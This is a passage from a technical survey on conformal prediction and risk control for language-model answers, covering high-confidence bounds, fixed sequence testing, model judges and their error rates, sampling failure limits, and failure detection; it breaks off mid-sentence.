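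The choice of bound strongly affects how strict the threshold can be. The table below shows the largest number of calibration misses allowed for α = 0.1, with δ = 0.05 for the two high-confidence bounds.

| Calibration questions | Average bound | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding (simple form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | none is few enough | none is few enough |
| 100 | 9 | 4 | none is few enough |
| 1,000 | 99 | 84 | 61 |
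| 10,000 | 999 | 950 | 877 |

With 100 questions, even a perfect calibration record gives a Hoeffding bound of 12%, so the only safe set is the one with every option. The exact binomial bound needs at least 29 questions, compared with 9 for the average bound. With 10,000 questions, the exact binomial bound gives a high-confidence guarantee at almost the same threshold as the average bound.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

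The argument about λ\* fails if the risk can rise as the threshold loosens, or if there are several settings to choose at once. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles these cases by testing, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds α. For miscoverage, the p-value is the probability of seeing so few misses in n questions if the true rate were α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting's risk is at most α.

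Testing many settings gives many chances of a false pass. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 thresholds, 1,000 questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a setting passes only if its p-value is at most 0.0005, which lowers the number of misses allowed from 84 to 69.

Fixed sequence testing avoids this drawback. The user puts the settings in order before looking at the calibration data, tests each one at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can accept an unsafe setting, meaning one whose true risk exceeds α, only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test. The chance of that is at most δ, however many settings there are. For multiple-choice sets, the natural order starts with the threshold that keeps every option and tightens from there. With 1,000 questions, this gives the same limit of 84 misses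 as the exact binomial bound above.

The guarantee covers all the accepted settings at once, so the user may then pick any of them, even by comparing set sizes on the same calibration questions. The order affects only how many settings the procedure tests. If an unpromising setting comes early, the procedure stops there and never tests better ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore suggest learning the order from a separate part of the data when there is no natural one.

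*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested rules for deciding which answers to release, over 300 random calibration draws. At its main target, the Bonferroni correction approved no rule in any draw. Two orders for testing the rules, both learned from other problems, approved a rule in 23 and 22 draws, so each still left the user without an approved rule in more than 90% of draws. At a stricter target of 0.5%, no order approved any rule.

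Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested 200 thresholds in a fixed order to limit the error among the answers a model gives. At strict targets, Kotte could certify 51 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with a bound that accounts for the observed variance, and 80 with a bound based on a betting argument. The better bounds helped, but most combinations failed under all three. At a target of 0.10, the main obstacle on most tasks was that the models' error rates were far above that target.

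*When to Forget* (2026) extends the method to two risks at once, for rules that edit an AI agent's working context. A rule passes only if exact binomial tests support the limits on both risks, with each test using half the total error probability. If no rule passes, the agent keeps its context unchanged.

All these tests assume independent calibration examples, and sampling several answers to each question can easily break this assumption. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* used an average of 4.74 answers per problem on 492 problems, and the correlation between errors on the same problem was 0.45. By the standard formula for clustered data, these roughly 2,330 answers carry as much information as about 870 independent ones. A Clopper–Pearson bound that counts every answer separately would be too optimistic. One remedy is to keep a single answer per problem.

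### One deployment or many

An average bound looks tighter than a high-confidence bound on the same data because the two describe different quantities. In the example with 50 misses, a procedure that always picks the threshold with 50 misses in 1,000 has an average miscoverage of 51/1,001, or 5.1%. The Clopper–Pearson figure was 6.3% and the Hoeffding figure 8.9%. The 5.1% is the mean miscoverage rate across calibration sets, whereas only 5% of calibration sets lead to a rate above 6.3%. With δ = 0.5, the Clopper–Pearson bound would also be about 5.1%.

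For a single deployment, the high-confidence guarantee is usually the better choice. A hospital that calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year is stuck with that threshold's miscoverage rate, even if thresholds from other calibration sets would miss less often. The average bound suits an organisation that recalibrates often, or that sets hundreds of thresholds from separate calibration sets and cares about the total number of misses, because thresholds that miss too often are offset by others that miss less.

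The requirement is even stricter when many deployments must all meet the target. With δ = 0.05, about 5 in 100 deployments could exceed α. To be 95% sure that none of the 100 does, each needs δ = 0.0005. With 1,000 calibration questions, that allows at most 69 misses, the same limit as under the Bonferroni correction.

A high-confidence guarantee can also be mistaken for a bound on the probability of a fixed event, such as a system entering an unsafe state. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found that several papers on the safety of control systems had used it this way. Their counterexample has two calibration points, each either safe or unsafe. The procedure returns the set "safe or unsafe" if both points are unsafe, and "safe" otherwise. If the true probability of an unsafe state is above the guarantee's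 error limit, the procedure meets its guarantee only by returning the uninformative set "safe or unsafe" often enough. In that case, a user who sees "safe" and concludes that the probability is below the limit is wrong.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is appropriate for a fixed event, such as the most frequent answer being correct. If that answer is correct on 450 of 500 calibration questions, Mouzouni's coverage figure is 89.8%, but the Clopper–Pearson lower bound at 95% confidence is about 87.5%.

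Once a system's threshold is fixed, the same tool can check other properties, such as how often the system returns a single answer that is wrong. Zwart recommends using a separate set of audit questions for this, because the calibration questions helped determine the threshold and their counts no longer follow a binomial distribution. Each bound holds for one rate that the user named in advance, but not if the user compares several thresholds on the audit questions and picks the one that looks best.

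## Judging and scoring free-text answers

To build a prediction set from sampled text, a system needs a correctness rule to judge answers against the reference and a nonconformity score to rank them. It must be able to compute the score without the reference, because a new question comes without one. In the notation of *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), A(x, y) is 1 when answer y to question x is correct and 0 otherwise, and V(x, y) is the score, with lower values for better answers. Each calibration question contributes the best score of any correct answer:

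$$S(x)=\min\{V(x,y) : y \text{ sampled for } x,\ A(x,y)=1\}.$$

If a set keeps every answer that scores λ or less, it contains a correct answer exactly when S(x) ≤ λ. The rest of the procedure is the same as for multiple-choice questions, except that S(x) replaces the correct option's score.

The rule for judging answers correct determines which errors the guarantee limits, so a 10% bound means something different under a lenient rule than under a strict one. The score affects only how many answers the set needs to meet the target.

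### Rules for accepting an answer

One question in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, asks who was the man behind The Chipmunks. Suppose the reference answer is "David Seville". "Ross Bagdasarian" is also correct, because Seville was Bagdasarian's stage name, but some scoring rules would reject it.

Exact match accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. It rejects "Ross Bagdasarian" unless the reference lists that name too. Looser versions measure how many words the answer and the reference share, and accept the answer if the overlap is above some cutoff.

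Sentence similarity uses an encoder, a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. An answer is accepted if its similarity to the reference exceeds a cutoff, which Hu and colleagues set at 0.6 by default. Two sentences that differ only in a date can get very similar lists, so a low cutoff accepts wrong answers.

Entailment rules test whether one text follows from the other. "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but the reverse does not hold. Strict two-way entailment therefore rejects "Kentucky" when the reference is Hodgenville. The rule Hu and colleagues call bi-entailment would accept "Kentucky", because it requires entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction in either.

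The fourth option is to have another language model judge the answer, given the question and the reference. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven correctness rules with human judgements of 450 answers. Model judges agreed best with the annotators, and most of the word-overlap and similarity rules agreed poorly. The best cutoff varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) reports a correlation with human judgement of at least 0.65 for every model judge it tested, against 0.45 for word overlap with a lenient cutoff.

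Model judges are about as reliable as people on short answers, so a model judge with access to the reference answer is the best default for grading them. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators checked 400 answers graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement, scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.97 and 0.93 between Gemini and each annotator, and 0.95 between the annotators. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that even a model with 4 billion parameters graded at a near-human level, as long as it saw the reference answer.

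### How much the rule changes the result

Hu and colleagues measured the share of TriviaQA questions for which LLaMA-3.1-8B produced no acceptable answer. The table gives their results.

| Correctness rule | 5 answers drawn | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
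| "Bi-entailment" | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |

The similarity cutoff affects the failure rate more here than the number of answers does. The model fails more often with 20 answers and a cutoff of 0.7 than with 5 answers and a cutoff of 0.6. The rule for judging answers can matter as much as the model. Under bi-entailment with 5 answers, moving to the 70B version of LLaMA-3.1 lowers the failure rate from 17.8% to 6.9%. Lowering the similarity cutoff from 0.7 to 0.55 reduces the smaller model's failure rate by about as much, from 13.5% to 2.5%, without improving any answer.

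The bound on sampling failure held under every rule in the table, so a good coverage figure is not very informative unless it is reported with the rule used.

Changing the encoder can have an even larger effect. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Ilia Azizi reran part of the analysis with four sentence encoders, keeping the sampled answers and all the numerical cutoffs the same. On TriviaQA, switching from the default encoder to one of the others raised the share of questions with a matching answer from 78% to 100%, and coverage from 81% to 100%. Each encoder also grouped the answers by meaning, and this one put all the answers to each question into a single group. Its sets each contained one group and had no misses, but they gave the user no information.

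Small bugs can have the same effect. Azizi found a reference alias that was just a flag emoji. The clean-up step turned it into an empty string, which matched every answer. The bug affected only six of 10,520 labels, but nobody would have noticed it from the coverage figures.

### What a faulty judge does to the bound

Calibration with a model judge limits the probability that the set contains no answer the judge accepts. Users care about the probability that it contains no answer that is truly correct. A set with no truly correct answer either contains nothing the judge accepts, or passes only because the judge wrongly accepted something in it. If β is the probability of passing only by mistake, then

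$$P(\text{no truly correct answer}) \le \alpha+\beta.$$

The judge can also make the set look worse than it is by rejecting correct answers. If γ is the probability that the set contains a correct answer but the judge rejects every answer in it, the true miscoverage is exactly the judged miscoverage plus β minus γ. For example, if the judged miscoverage is 10%, β = 4% and γ = 1%, the true miscoverage is 13%.

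β is the probability that a set contains only wrong answers but the judge still passes it, so it differs from the judge's error rate on single answers. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, independently. A set of five wrong answers then passes with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If 20% of all sets consist of five wrong answers, β is about 1.9%, and measured miscoverage would be 18.1% instead of 20%. A lenient judge has more chances to err on larger sets, though its errors will be correlated when several answers mean the same thing.

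Judges differ in the direction of their mistakes. On legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It typically erred by rejecting answers that were right but underspecified. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which covers open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge mostly erred by being lenient. The paper treats leniency as preferable to strictness for ranking models. Leniency is worse for a bound on miscoverage, however, because wrongful acceptances can break the guarantee, while wrongful rejections only make sets larger. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared three judges with a human grader on questions about medical images, and the judges erred in different directions. Taking a majority vote among them brought no clear improvement.

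*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that the same judge model's verdicts can also change with the prompt. Because the prompt is part of the correctness rule, anyone reporting a guarantee should report the prompt too.

#### Why random errors look harmless

Much of the research on faulty labels is reassuring. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated an image classifier on labels from a single annotator, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. With a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time. A random wrong label usually gets a bad score from the model, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger.

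When a procedure limits the error rate among a language model's accepted answers or claims, random errors in the calibration labels can make it far too strict. When *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random, the true error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, and the share of cases in which the system abstained rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026) and *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) report similar results. This happens because the flipped labels raise the observed error rate. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong and 10% of labels flip, the observed error rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14%.

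This reassurance does not apply well to sampled answer sets, for two reasons. First, a set passes if the judge accepts any one of its answers. If the judge randomly flips 5% of its verdicts, a set of five wrong answers passes 23% of the time, whereas a set of five correct answers almost never fails. Errors that are symmetric for single answers can therefore make the scoring of sets lenient.

Second, a real judge's errors are not symmetric. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports that its calibration labels missed about one unsupported claim in three, so the true factuality rate may be lower than the reported one. If a judge misses a third of all errors and raises no false alarms, a measured error rate of 10% means a true rate of 15%. Einbinder and colleagues also found that coverage fell in a one-sided case, where noise changed the labels of rare classes to the most frequent class.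 They proved that any label noise lowers coverage for at least one choice of score.

*Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) explains that coverage carries over from noisy to true labels if the true labels are at least as likely as the noisy ones to score below the threshold. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a case where this fails. A label drawn at random from K options lands in the set with probability equal to the set's share of the options. If the sets contain more than 1 − α of the options, they cover random labels more than 1 − α of the time, and the threshold ends up too strict.

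Corrections for labeling errors exist, but they need assumptions that a model judge may not meet. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that error-free labels would give, provided that the noise level is known and the errors depend only on the true label. A model judge probably violates the second assumption by erring more on some questions than on others with the same correct answer.

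It is more practical to estimate β. People check the judge's verdicts on prediction sets for a separate sample of questions and count the sets that passed only because the judge made a mistake. With 3 such sets among 300, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on β at 95% confidence is about 2.6%. If the threshold has a high-confidence guarantee with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, true miscoverage is at most 12.6% with probability at least 90%.

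Checking only the answers that the matching rule rejected gives an idea of γ but not of β, which depends on the matches that the rule accepted. Azizi's audit covered only rejected answers. Two model judges re-examined 4,118 cases in which the rule had found no correct answer among one model's samples for a question. One judge found 168 overlooked matches, and the other agreed with 73 of them.

### Scores for sampled answers

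The most direct score uses the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the pieces of text it generates one at a time). This penalises long answers, since even ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of only 0.35. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens removes most of this penalty, but an answer that can be worded in many ways still has its probability split among those wordings.

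Grouping answers by meaning avoids that problem. Suppose ten samples for the Chipmunks question contain "Ross Bagdasarian" four times, "Walt Disney" three times, "David Seville" twice and "Chuck Jones" once. If the system groups Bagdasarian and Seville, who are the same man, the three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Hu and colleagues score each group as one minus its share, which gives 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 then keeps two groups. If the system leaves Bagdasarian and Seville separate, the scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the same threshold keeps three.

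There are two common ways to form the groups. One merges answers that entail each other. The other, which Azizi uses, takes the first answer as a seed, adds every answer whose similarity to it is at least 0.7, and repeats with the answers left over. This second method is fast, but the groups depend on the order in which the answers were generated. If the user sees only one answer per group, the correctness rule should check that answer. Otherwise a correct answer the user never sees, in a mostly wrong group, can count as coverage.

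Semantic entropy summarises the groups in one number, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. It is zero when all the answers agree, 0.90 for the three groups above, and 1.28 for the four. Because it describes the question as a whole, it cannot rank individual answers. It can only loosen the threshold for uncertain questions or serve as one part of a combined score.

| Score | Works without token probabilities | Ranks answers to the same question |
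|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | No | Yes |
| Share of samples with the same meaning | Yes | Yes |
| Average similarity to the other samples | Yes | Yes |
| Semantic entropy from group shares | Yes | No |
| Semantic entropy from answer probabilities | No | No |

When a developer withholds token probabilities, only the scores computed from samples remain.

A combined score can rate an answer from a scattered set of samples above one from a unanimous set. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* combines token-based uncertainty, average similarity to the other samples, and the size of the answer's group (the samples with the same meaning) relative to the largest group. It rescales the first two within each question, so they measure only how an answer compares with the others for that question. If all the samples are identical, every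 answer gets a reliability of 0.5. If all the samples have different meanings, each forms a group of one, and the above-average answers get more than 0.5.

### What a poor score costs

As with multiple-choice questions, the bound holds even if the score is flawed, as long as the score is fixed before calibration. The rank argument requires only that the values of S(x) be exchangeable, and applying the same score and correctness rule to every question ensures this. The new question's value is then at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, and the threshold is finite, the set contains an answer the rule accepts.

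Less accurate scores require larger sets. Suppose every question comes with ten different answers, exactly one of them correct, and an answer's score is its position in a ranking. A good ranking puts the correct answer first on 70% of questions, second on 20%, and lower on the rest. With plenty of calibration data and α = 0.1, the set must contain two answers. A random ranking puts the correct answer in each position 10% of the time, so the set must contain nine answers to give the same 10% miscoverage. If the good ranking were reversed, the set would have to contain all ten.

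## When none of the sampled answers is correct

A quiz question in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* asks which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. The answer is Amsterdam. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 50 times, naming Antwerp in 72% of its answers and Madrid in the other 28%. The prediction set contained both cities but not Amsterdam. No threshold could have added Amsterdam, because a threshold can only remove answers from the sample.

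### Two sources of miscoverage

Let p be the probability of a sampling failure, in which no sampled answer is correct. Among the remaining questions, let s be the probability of a selection failure, in which the threshold removes every correct answer. A sampling failure always leaves the set without a correct answer, so the overall miscoverage is

$$P(\text{miss}) = p + s\,(1-p).$$

Hu and colleagues base their method on this identity. The threshold affects only s. The loosest threshold keeps every sampled answer, which reduces s to zero and leaves a miscoverage of p.

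Hu and colleagues found that with five sampled answers per question, LLaMA-3.1-8B produced no correct answer on 17.8% of TriviaQA questions. Suppose a calibrated threshold then removes every correct answer on 10% of the other questions. The overall miscoverage is 0.178 + 0.10 × 0.822, or about 0.26, so a user who is told that the threshold has a 90% guarantee will find a correct answer in only about 74% of the sets. Adding the two rates gives 0.278, a valid upper bound but slightly too high, because a question without a correct sample can't also have a selection failure.

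The identity also shows how much selection failure a given overall target α leaves room for:

$$s \le \frac{\alpha-p}{1-p}.$$

The share of questions with no correct sample is p = 0.178, so an overall target of 0.10 is impossible. A target of 0.20 is possible only if the threshold fails on at most 2.7% of the questions that have a correct sample. For the 70B version of the model, p is 0.069, so a target of 0.10 is possible if the threshold fails on at most 3.3% of the questions that have a correct sample.

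Some methods discard the calibration questions that have no correct sample. The resulting threshold limits s but not p, so its guarantee covers only the questions on which sampling succeeds, and a user can't tell which those are. Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, keep the questions with no correct sample and give them an infinite nonconformity score. They warn that discarding such questions changes the calibration distribution, which can be especially harmful when the new questions come from another subject.

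### The lowest target that the calibration data support

The true value of p is unknown, so users have to estimate it from the calibration questions. In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Ye Li and colleagues estimate it with a "minimum risk level" of m/(n+1), where m is the number of the n calibration questions that have no correct sample. Under their theorem, miscoverage is at most α for any target α at or above this level.

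The experiments used six datasets, including TriviaQA and sets of medical and financial questions, and five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model generated 20 answers to each of 4,000 questions per dataset, and half the questions were used for calibration. Averaged over 100 random splits, coverage typically fell short when the target error rate was below the achievable minimum, and met or closely followed the target when the rate was above that minimum. A stricter correctness rule raised the minimum but didn't change this pattern.

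Despite its failures, sampling was worthwhile in the experiments because the share of questions with at least one correct sample was generally higher than the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer. The gap widened under stricter rules.

The theorem has two problems, however. The first is a missing 1. The selection rule counts the new question as a miss in advance, so it can find a threshold only if

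$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 19 calibration questions and one sampling failure, the stated minimum is 1/20, or 0.05, but even the loosest threshold gives 2/20, or 0.10. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers a target of 0.07, even though no threshold passes the rule. With the 2,000 calibration questions that Li and colleagues used, the two minimums differ by only 0.05 percentage points, so their experiments could not have revealed the error.

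Wang and colleagues state the same minimum, with the same gap. If the target error rate is too low, the threshold's rank falls among the failed questions, so the threshold becomes infinite. A new question with an infinite score then passes the rank test, because its score is no greater than the threshold, even though its prediction set contains no correct answer.

The second problem is that the minimum depends on the calibration data. Call the calibration feasible if (m+1)/(n+1) is at most α. One might expect miscoverage to be at most α whenever the calibration is feasible, but what can be proved is weaker:

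$$P(\text{feasible and missed}) \le \alpha.$$

The proof adapts Angelopoulos and colleagues' proof, which uses λ′, the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 questions is at most α. A sampling failure has a loss of 1 at every threshold, which violates the condition that ensures λ′ exists. But when the calibration is feasible, λ′ still exists because the average loss at the loosest threshold is at most (m+1)/(n+1) ≤ α, even if the new question fails too. Whether λ′ exists depends on all n+1 questions in the same way, so the rest of the proof works for these cases.

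To see why the stronger statement is false, suppose the questions are independent draws, the true sampling failure rate is 11%, and the target is 0.10. With 1,000 calibration questions, calibration is feasible if at most 99 fail, which happens for about one calibration set in seven. The next question is independent of the calibration set, so it still has an 11% chance of a sampling failure. The probability of a miss given that calibration is feasible is therefore at least 11%, while the probability that calibration is feasible and the answer set misses is under 2%.

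With this much data, an infeasible target is likely to look feasible only when the failure rate is close to it, so the shortfall is small. Small calibration sets are riskier. With 19 questions and a failure rate of 17.8%, about 12% of calibration sets would make a target of 10% look feasible.

A user can guard against this by requiring a high-confidence upper bound on the failure rate to be below α. With 1,000 questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson bound again allows at most 84 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 11% would pass this test on fewer than 1% of calibration sets.

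### How low the ceiling can be

Coverage cannot exceed 1 − p, the share of questions with at least one correct sampled answer, which Azizi calls the match rate. To measure this share, Azizi took 2,104 questions from six benchmarks and had each model write five rewordings or clarifications of every question. The model then answered each version ten times, giving 50 answers per question. The system grouped these answers by meaning and built prediction sets from the groups, targeting 90% coverage. The table shows the coverage three small open models reached.

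| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (synthetic instructions, some ambiguous) | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA (search queries, some ambiguous) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
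| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

Coverage equaled the match rate in 16 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were Qwen and Ministral on AmbigInst, where the match rates were 100% and 88.0%. Some test sets had as few as 60 questions, so individual figures could be off by several points. SimpleQA is an extreme case by design, because its makers collected questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong.

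Coverage equals the match rate because calibration loosens the threshold until the sets contain every group of answers. The sets are still small. For Qwen3-8B, they averaged 1.82 groups on TriviaQA, where coverage was 81%, and 1.77 on SimpleQA, where it was 37%. Their size shows only that the model repeatedly gave the same few answers, although a short list normally suggests that a model is fairly confident. A user therefore cannot tell from the length of the list that most of the SimpleQA sets omit the correct answer.

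Azizi's correctness rule can accept an answer that has only slight word overlap with the reference, so the true ceilings may be lower than the reported ones. Wrongly rejected answers seem to matter less, since the model judge's recheck of the unmatched questions raised the match rate by at most 5 points for any combination of model and benchmark.

### What reduces sampling failure

Drawing more answers helps, but each extra answer helps less. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B, going from 5 to 10 answers lowered the failure rate by 4.0 points, while going from 15 to 20 lowered it by only 1.2. Azizi found the same pattern. Going from 5 to 50 answers raised the match rate by 3.0 to 13.8 points for the 26 combinations with room to improve, and most of the gain came early. Even with 50 answers, no model matched more than 57.2% of the PopQA questions.

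Sampling more answers reduces the failure rate slowly because questions differ greatly in difficulty. If each answer to a question is correct with probability q, then K independent answers are all wrong with probability (1−q)ᴷ. For q = 0.2, this falls from 33% with 5 answers to about 1% with 20. For q = 0.01, it falls only from 95% to 82%, and for q = 0 it stays at 100%. If all the TriviaQA questions had been equally hard for LLaMA-3.1-8B, its failure rate of 17.8% with 5 answers would have fallen to 0.1% with 20. The measured rate was 10.7%, so most of the remaining failures must be on questions that the model almost never gets right.

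A larger model of the same family raised the match rate modestly. Azizi generated new answers with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using the same questions and number of samples. The match rate over all questions was 61.1% with the 8B model and 66.0% with the 32B model. It rose by 13.5 points on AmbigQA and 10.7 on OpenNQ, but only by 4.4 on PopQA and 1.6 on SimpleQA. Both models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode. Small differences may be noise because this was a single run.

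Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. For any two of the three small models, either both or neither produced a correct sample on about 81% of questions, compared with the 50 to 53% expected if their failures were unrelated. This limits what a second model can add. In a pilot study by Azizi, several base models produced a correct sample for 62.9% of questions on average, and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did so for 71.3%. Pooling both sets of answers raised the figure to 76.6% but required running two models.

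Sending only the difficult questions to a larger model worked poorly where it mattered most. On SimpleQA, the procedure for deciding how many questions to send to the larger model set that number to zero for every base model. On PopQA, the 32B model rescued at most 1.3% of the questions that the system would otherwise have declined.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that the models lack the facts. Looking up the facts before answering may work better than sampling more. Azizi lists retrieval among the ways to raise the match rate but didn't test it. The leading models of late 2026 are far larger than any in these experiments and would probably have lower failure rates, but the identity applies to them too.

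Changes made after sampling don't reduce p. A better nonconformity score makes the sets smaller, and more calibration questions give a more precise estimate of p, but neither adds a correct answer to the sample.

### Predicting failure from the question

If a system could predict which questions will have a correct sample, it could offer a stronger guarantee for those questions. Azizi trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to make this prediction before the model generates any answers. Its inputs are a numerical representation of the question's meaning, along with surface features such as length, first word and number of capitalised words. The system then calibrates a separate threshold on the questions that the classifier predicts will have a correct sample, a form of calibration by group.

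Let ρ be the rate of false predictions, meaning the share of questions in the predicted group that turn out to have no correct sample. Azizi's theorem gives limits on the coverage within the group:

$$1-\alpha-\rho \;\le\; P(\text{covered}\mid\text{predicted to succeed}) \;\le\; 1-\rho.$$

The upper limit holds because a set can cover the correct answer only if the sample contains it. For the lower limit, the usual rank argument applies within the group, so a new question's score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Some questions that meet the threshold may have no correct answer in the sample, and subtracting ρ allows for the worst case. The classifier must come from separate data, because otherwise the calibration questions and the new question would not be exchangeable within the group.

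The penalty in the lower limit comes partly from the scoring. Azizi gives a failed question the highest ordinary score and divides it by a weight that grows with the model's uncertainty, so the result can fall below the threshold. If failed questions had infinite scores, as in Wang and colleagues, any finite threshold would treat them all as misses, and calibration would already count these misses towards α. For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only 85% coverage, whereas coverage would be about 90% with infinite scores and a large calibration set.

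The upper limit matters more in practice because the classifier makes many false predictions. Azizi tested three cut-offs for the classifier's predicted probability of success, using match labels that a model judge had corrected.

| Cut-off | Questions in the predicted group | False predictions (ρ) | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 32.9% | 67.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
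| 0.7 | 19.2% | 16.1% | 83.9% |

Even the strictest cut-off, which leaves out four fifths of the questions, doesn't make 90% coverage possible on average.

In the main experiment, coverage averaged 0.74 in the predicted group and 0.65 over all questions. The predicted group contains easier questions, so this doesn't mean the method raised coverage by nine points. The 0.74 also comes from only 78 of the 120 evaluations. In the other 42, the classifier was barely better than chance or had only one kind of example to learn from, and Azizi substituted the true labels, which wouldn't be available in real use. Azizi rightly reports those cases separately, but the 0.74 therefore describes only cases where the classifier worked reasonably well. Azizi also used calibration labels to choose which evaluations to leave out, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the remaining 78.

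The classifier might improve with better information about the subject. PopQA includes a measure of each subject's popularity. Adding this measure to a version of the classifier that used only surface features lowered the rate of false predictions from 29.0% to 24.3%, but it may not be available for a new question.

### Detecting failure after sampling

After the model has answered, its answers provide evidence about whether any of them is correct. Azizi compared several failure detectors by AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher risk score to a random question without a correct sample than to a random question with one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The figures are averages over 29 combinations of model and benchmark.

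| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Learned detector combining 15 features | 0.780 |
| Logistic regression trained on the same model and benchmark | 0.716 |
| Disagreement among answers to the same wording of the question | 0.696 |
| Disagreement among all 50 answers | 0.674 |
| Classifier that sees only the question | 0.649 |
| One minus the share of the largest group | 0.585 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.550 |

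The learned detector combines measures of disagreement, group sizes, how often the model refused to answer, and a prediction from the question alone. Azizi trained it on the other model–benchmark combinations, which included the same questions answered by other models, so its score may be too high for new questions. When Azizi also excluded every model of the same family from training, the AUROC fell to 0.751, but the training and test questions still overlapped.

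The Good–Turing estimate does poorly because it estimates only how likely the next answer is to be new, using the share of answers that appear exactly once. In the museum example, 36 answers were Antwerp and 14 were Madrid, so the estimate is zero. The model would probably have given few other answers however many times it was sampled, and both of these were wrong.

A detector can warn that a prediction set may be missing the correct answer. Azizi counted a set as a success if it contained the correct answer, or if it carried the warning and none of the sampled answers was correct. With a 90% target, the learned detector reached 92.4%, but it flagged 45.9% of sets, and only 56.9% of those warnings were right. The Good–Turing rule reached 98.9% because it flagged 87.8% of sets. Ordinary coverage was still only 65.2%, so this success rate means little unless it is reported with the frequency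 of warnings.

A system can also decline the questions it considers risky and bring miscoverage on the others below p. Kotte proves a lower limit on how many questions it must decline. In the best case, every declined question is a sampling failure. If the system declines a fraction d of all questions, failures then make up (p−d)/(1−d) of the rest, and keeping this at or below α requires

$$d \ge \frac{p-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

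For α = 0.1, a perfect detector would have to decline 8.7% of questions when p = 0.178, and 59% for Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA. Real detectors have to decline more because they also flag questions that have a correct sample. To catch 90% of the questions with no correct sample, Azizi's learned detector would on average also flag 54% of the questions that have one.

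## Choosing how many answers to draw and which to keep

A system that builds a prediction set from sampled answers has to choose how many answers to draw for each question (the sampling budget) and which of them to keep. Drawing too few causes sampling failures, and keeping too few causes selection failures. The published methods differ in which of these choices they calibrate, and some of their guarantees cover only one kind of failure.

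### Calibrating only where sampling succeeded

With a fixed budget, only the threshold needs calibrating. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, do this for models that return nothing but text. They draw ten answers per question and group them by meaning. Each answer y then gets the score

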